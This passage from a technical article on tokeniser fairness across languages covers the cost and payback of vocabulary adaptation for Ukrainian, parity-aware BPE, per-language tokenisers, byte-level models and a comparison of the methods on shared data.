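Finally, both models have to run at the same numerical precision. On some GPUs the 12B Gemma 3 models overflow a common 16-bit number format, which makes every score invalid.

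### When the adaptation pays for itself

If C is the cost of the adaptation, M the number of target-language tokens a service uses each month with the old tokeniser, and p the cost per token, then

months to break even = C / (M × p × (1 − F_new / F_old))

where F_old and F_new are the fertilities before and after. Take a service that runs Gemma 3 12B in Ukrainian and uses 20 billion tokens a month, or very roughly five million queries of the size costed earlier. The hosting company Featherless lists Lapa at $0.20 for input and $0.60 for output, presumably per million tokens, so p is about $0.40 per million if the two are equally long. The monthly bill is $8,000. The new vocabulary cuts the token count by 33%, which saves about $2,630 a month.

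Training Llama 3 8B with TokAlign took about 99 GPU hours per billion tokens. If training time grows in proportion to model size, training a 12B model on 12 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU hours, or $4,400 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. If staff time for the data, the tokeniser and the tests adds $36,000, the total is $40,400 and the adaptation pays for itself after about 15 months. With 11,520 GPU hours of training, the maximum in eBay's budget, it would pay for itself after about 25 months.

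Only target-language tokens count towards M, since English text gets no shorter. A team with spare capacity on its own machines saves time but no money. Payback takes longer if token prices fall or the next base model has a better tokeniser. On Dobrovolskyi's Ukrainian corpus, moving from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 cut the token count by 29% without retraining, slightly more than T-Tech's new vocabulary saved on average across its eight Cyrillic languages.

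## Building a more even tokeniser before training

A team that has not yet trained its model can build a tokeniser that treats its languages more evenly. The team first has to decide what "evenly" means, because equal token counts, equal compression and equal accuracy are different goals.

With equal token counts, the same content takes the same number of tokens in every language, so users pay the same price, wait equally long and can fit the same amount of content into the context window. Equal compression means that each token holds the same amount of text, for example the same number of bytes. This can still leave token counts unequal, because some languages need more bytes than others. Petrov and colleagues found that Burmese needs 3.51 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so a tokeniser that packed four bytes into every token in both languages would still give Burmese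 3.51 times as many tokens. Equal token counts, in turn, do not guarantee equal accuracy, where the model answers equally well in every language.

### Parity-aware BPE

Ordinary BPE gives most of its merges to the best-represented language. Parity-aware BPE, developed by Foroutan and colleagues, changes the rule for choosing merges. It needs a large training corpus with each text labelled by language, and a small parallel corpus that shows which language is behind. It repeats four steps until the vocabulary is full.

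1. Split the parallel corpus with the merges learned so far, and count the tokens in each language.
2. Pick the language with the most tokens.
3. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in that language's training text alone.
4. Add this merge to the list and apply it to the text of every language.

In mathematical terms, the method looks for the merge list that maximises

min over languages L of (sentences in the parallel corpus / tokens they take in L)

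The authors call this ratio compression. Because the sentences are translations of each other, making it equal also makes the token counts equal.

The earlier toy corpus shows the difference. It has 21 English words and two copies of "також" ("also"), and the tokeniser can make six merges. Suppose the parallel corpus contains only the pair "also" and "також", which start as four and ten bytes. The Ukrainian word has more tokens, so the first merge comes from Ukrainian text. All the pairs there occur twice, and the earliest, D1 + 82, makes the letter т. "Також" now has nine tokens, still more than "also", so the next five merges come from Ukrainian text too.

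| After six merges | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE |
|---|---|---|
| Merges from Ukrainian text | 0 | 6 |
| Tokens in "also" | 1 | 4 |
| Tokens in "також" | 10 | 4 |
| Tokens in the whole corpus | 47 | 83 |

The two words end up equal, but the corpus is 77% longer. The toy example exaggerates this increase because English loses all its merges, whereas in a real vocabulary it would lose mainly its rarest entries. Petrov and colleagues found that English text becomes 10% longer when the cl100k vocabulary is cut to a third of its size, and 30% longer when it is cut to a tenth.

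### What the evenness costs

Foroutan and colleagues trained tokenisers with 128,000 entries on web text in 30 languages and tested them on FLORES. They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language takes the same number of tokens and near 1 when inequality is extreme. Parity-aware BPE lowered the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007. The average sentence took about 36 tokens with either method.

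Other settings gave smaller gains. On a different web corpus, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.067 to 0.027. Giving every language the same number of training documents, without changing BPE, lowered it only to 0.051. With 60 languages, including Ukrainian, parity-aware BPE lowered the coefficient from 0.144 to 0.083, and sentences became about 5% longer on average.

A more even tokeniser can lengthen training even when the average on FLORES stays at 36 tokens. FLORES has the same number of sentences in every language, so a gain in Telugu cancels an equal loss in English. A training corpus contains far more text in the large languages, so losses in those languages count for more. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, split 203 GB of web text in 11 languages, most of them Southeast Asian, with both kinds of tokeniser. Parity-aware BPE produced 14% more tokens, and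 training on them took 28% longer.

The method can also waste merges on a language whose words the pre-tokenisation rule cuts into small chunks. Merges soon stop helping that language, but the method keeps choosing it because it still lags behind the others. Foroutan and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits each of 30 languages to about one in 15 merges. Another version learns the first half of its merges in the ordinary way and the second half with the parity rule, which gave a Gini coefficient of 0.015. A parallel corpus of 100 sentences was enough to reach 0.014.

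To check for harm to the model, the researchers trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and tested them in 22 languages. With the half-and-half version, accuracy rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two, but most of the changes were within the margin of error. This is weak evidence either way because the models were barely better than guessing. They scored 43 to 44% in English, against 35.5% for guessing, and did no better than chance in Bengali. There was some sign of more even quality with parity-aware BPE, since ordinary BPE left a few languages much harder for the model to predict and parity-aware BPE did not.

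### Other ways to divide the vocabulary

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) presents a model for 34 European languages that uses ordinary BPE with adjusted training text. The team trained a tokeniser, counted its tokens on FLORES, changed each language's share of the text and repeated this until the counts were similar. The final vocabulary has 131,072 entries. This method also aims at equal token counts and needs no new algorithm, but it requires training the tokeniser many times.

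*MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) gives each of 21 languages its own BPE tokeniser with 8,000 entries, then combines the vocabularies. The languages share many tokens, so the combined vocabulary has under 120,000 entries instead of 168,000. Each tokeniser can have its own pre-tokenisation rule. The French one keeps "l'école" ("the school") in one chunk, while the usual rules split it at the apostrophe. The same approach would let a Ukrainian tokeniser learn "п'ять" ("five") as a single token. In models with a billion parameters, performance improved in 18 of the 21 languages and did not get worse in English.

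MoTo gives languages equal numbers of vocabulary entries, but Arnett and colleagues' experiments showed that this does not produce equal token counts. MoTo also requires identifying the language of each text before splitting it. If a Ukrainian message contains English words, the Ukrainian tokeniser breaks them into smaller pieces.

All these methods give one language more vocabulary entries by taking them from another. A larger vocabulary eases the competition but enlarges the embedding table and the output layer. Adding 100,000 entries to a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B would make it about a sixth larger. This matters less in large models, where these layers are a smaller share of the total.

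A team building a model for only Ukrainian and English may not need parity-aware BPE. If it expects 70% of its traffic to be in Ukrainian, ordinary BPE trained on text with roughly that mix should come close to the fewest tokens overall. In Dobrovolskyi's sweep, training text with 10% Ukrainian already gave most of the saving. Parity-aware BPE is more useful with dozens of languages, especially if the developers want to protect those with little traffic.

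### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model uses the 256 byte values as its tokens, so languages don't compete for places in the vocabulary. Each language still has its byte premium, the ratio of the bytes it needs to the bytes English needs for the same content. Petrov and colleagues measured byte and character premiums on FLORES.

| Language | Bytes relative to English | Characters relative to English |
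|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| Bulgarian | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| Burmese | 3.51 | 1.24 |
| Shan | 3.94 | 1.42 |

Bulgarian needs almost as few characters as English, so nearly all its byte premium comes from Cyrillic letters taking two bytes each. Ukrainian probably has a similar byte premium, which would be higher than its estimated token premium of 1.6 on o200k. Switching from bytes to characters removes this penalty, but Shan still needs more than four times as many tokens as Chinese.

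One option is to replace UTF-8. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) describes a code based on each character's script and category, with a consistent length across scripts. BPE then runs on these codes, so a Cyrillic letter no longer starts with a longer code than a Latin one, but the training text still determines which merges BPE learns.

In *MYTE*, Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues (2024) went further and gave codes to parts of words. They used a program to collect 4,096 recurring word parts from Wikipedia in each of 99 languages. They wrote each capital letter as a marker followed by the small letter, and used the bytes this freed to begin the codes for word parts. Within each group of scripts, the 64 most useful parts get two-byte codes, the next 4,096 get three-byte codes and the rest get four-byte codes. A five-letter Cyrillic word part, which takes ten bytes in UTF-8, therefore takes two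 to four.

This cut the highest premium among the 99 languages from 3.5 to 1.7 and made Burmese text almost 70% shorter. The gain does not extend to scripts outside the 99 languages. Santali, in the Ol Chiki script, still took 365 bytes per sentence, and its premium rose from 2.80 to 3.35 because English had become shorter.

Limisiewicz and colleagues trained MyT5 on the new codes and compared it with ByT5, a similar model that reads UTF-8. Across languages with little training data, MyT5 scored 75.3 on question answering against ByT5's 73.2, but 19.6 against 25.1 on turning sentences into structured commands. They also report that MyT5 predicts text far better, but their ByT5 baseline was faulty or poorly trained. In Latin-script languages, the largest ByT5 model needed 10.1 bits per English byte, more than the roughly 9 that random guessing would need.

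### Learning where to cut

Byte sequences are long. An English FLORES sentence has about 131 bytes, roughly five times its number of ordinary tokens. Many byte-level models therefore group bytes into segments, often called patches, and run most of their computation on those. This grouping can also be uneven across languages. If every segment is about five bytes long, an English segment covers a word, while a Telugu segment covers a quarter of a word.

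*MAGNET* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives each script its own small network that predicts where a segment ends. The model averages the byte vectors in each segment, processes the segments, and converts the result back into bytes. *MAGNET* sets each script's target segment length to the number of bytes per word in one of its languages. The target is 5 for English, 10 for Russian and 20 for Telugu, so a segment is about one word long in each. The nine training languages include Ukrainian, which uses the Russian target.

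MAGNET produced nearly equal segment counts across languages on FLORES. Indian languages needed about a fifth as many segments as with ordinary tokenisers or a single boundary network. As segments grew longer, accuracy hardly changed in Latin and Cyrillic scripts but fell by about 5% in Indian scripts. Equal token counts can therefore reduce accuracy in the languages they are meant to help. Designers also have to choose MAGNET's segmentation targets, which supports Alqahtani and colleagues' argument that byte-level methods move tokeniser design elsewhere instead of removing it.

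The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT, 2025) starts a new patch where a small model's prediction of the next byte is uncertain. This rule doesn't correct for a language having little training data, and Lee and colleagues found that BLT was about as uneven as ordinary BPE. *The Right Byte First* (2026) cites another study with the same finding.

Models that process every byte separately may be more accurate. In *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), the pure byte model had the strongest and most consistent results across languages, while the model with a tokeniser did poorly on average. Byte models come closer to equal accuracy across languages, but UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts, so text in those scripts still takes more computation to process. Byte models also need more computation to train. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that they predict text better than ordinary models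 of the same size, but worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

### Converting an existing model to bytes

Converting an existing model to work on bytes avoids most of the expense of pretraining a new one. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B with 39.3 billion tokens of training, under 1% of a usual pretraining budget. The gains were in spelling and code, and they note that UTF-8 may remain inefficient for languages other than English.

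In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and training it further, mostly on Chinese text and answers from the original model. This shrank the embedding table and the output layer from 1.27 billion numbers each to 2 million. In seven tests without step-by-step reasoning, the new model matched the original on four, but it lost four to six points on a Chinese exam and on following instructions. It became better at tasks involving the characters within words. However, it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed, because it now produces one byte per step and a Chinese character takes three bytes. This kind of conversion makes the problem worse for a team that wants to make Ukrainian cheaper or faster to process.

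### The methods on the same data

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same text in 11 languages, using each of four methods. The vocabularies had 90,000 entries, and MYTE had the same number of word parts. In the table, training time is in hours on eight H200 chips, and BLEU is a translation score out of 100.

| Method | Gini coefficient | Mean token premium | Training tokens (billions) | Training time (hours) | Cause and effect (%) | Logical inference (%) | Translation from English (BLEU) |
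|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.220 | 1.73 | 72 | 68 | 61.0 | 40.6 | 13.4 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 0.028 | 1.24 | 82 | 87 | 58.7 | 40.4 | 11.4 |
| MYTE | 0.086 | 1.23 | 269 | 300 | 54.9 | 42.5 | 14.8 |
| BLT | 0.212 | 2.87 | 42 | 160 | 53.3 | 36.3 | 10.8 |

Parity-aware BPE needs the least compute to get nearly equal token counts, but it did not make the models more accurate. Ordinary BPE scored higher than parity-aware BPE on cause and effect, translation and three English tests. MYTE did best on inference and translation, but took more than four times as long to train. All four models were weak (guessing would score 50% on cause and effect and 33% on inference), so the methods could rank differently with larger models.

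A larger vocabulary also made ordinary BPE more even. As the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 entries, ordinary BPE's Gini coefficient fell from 0.243 to 0.203, while parity-aware BPE's rose slightly, from 0.021 to 0.029. At the largest size, ordinary BPE's coefficient was still seven times as high.
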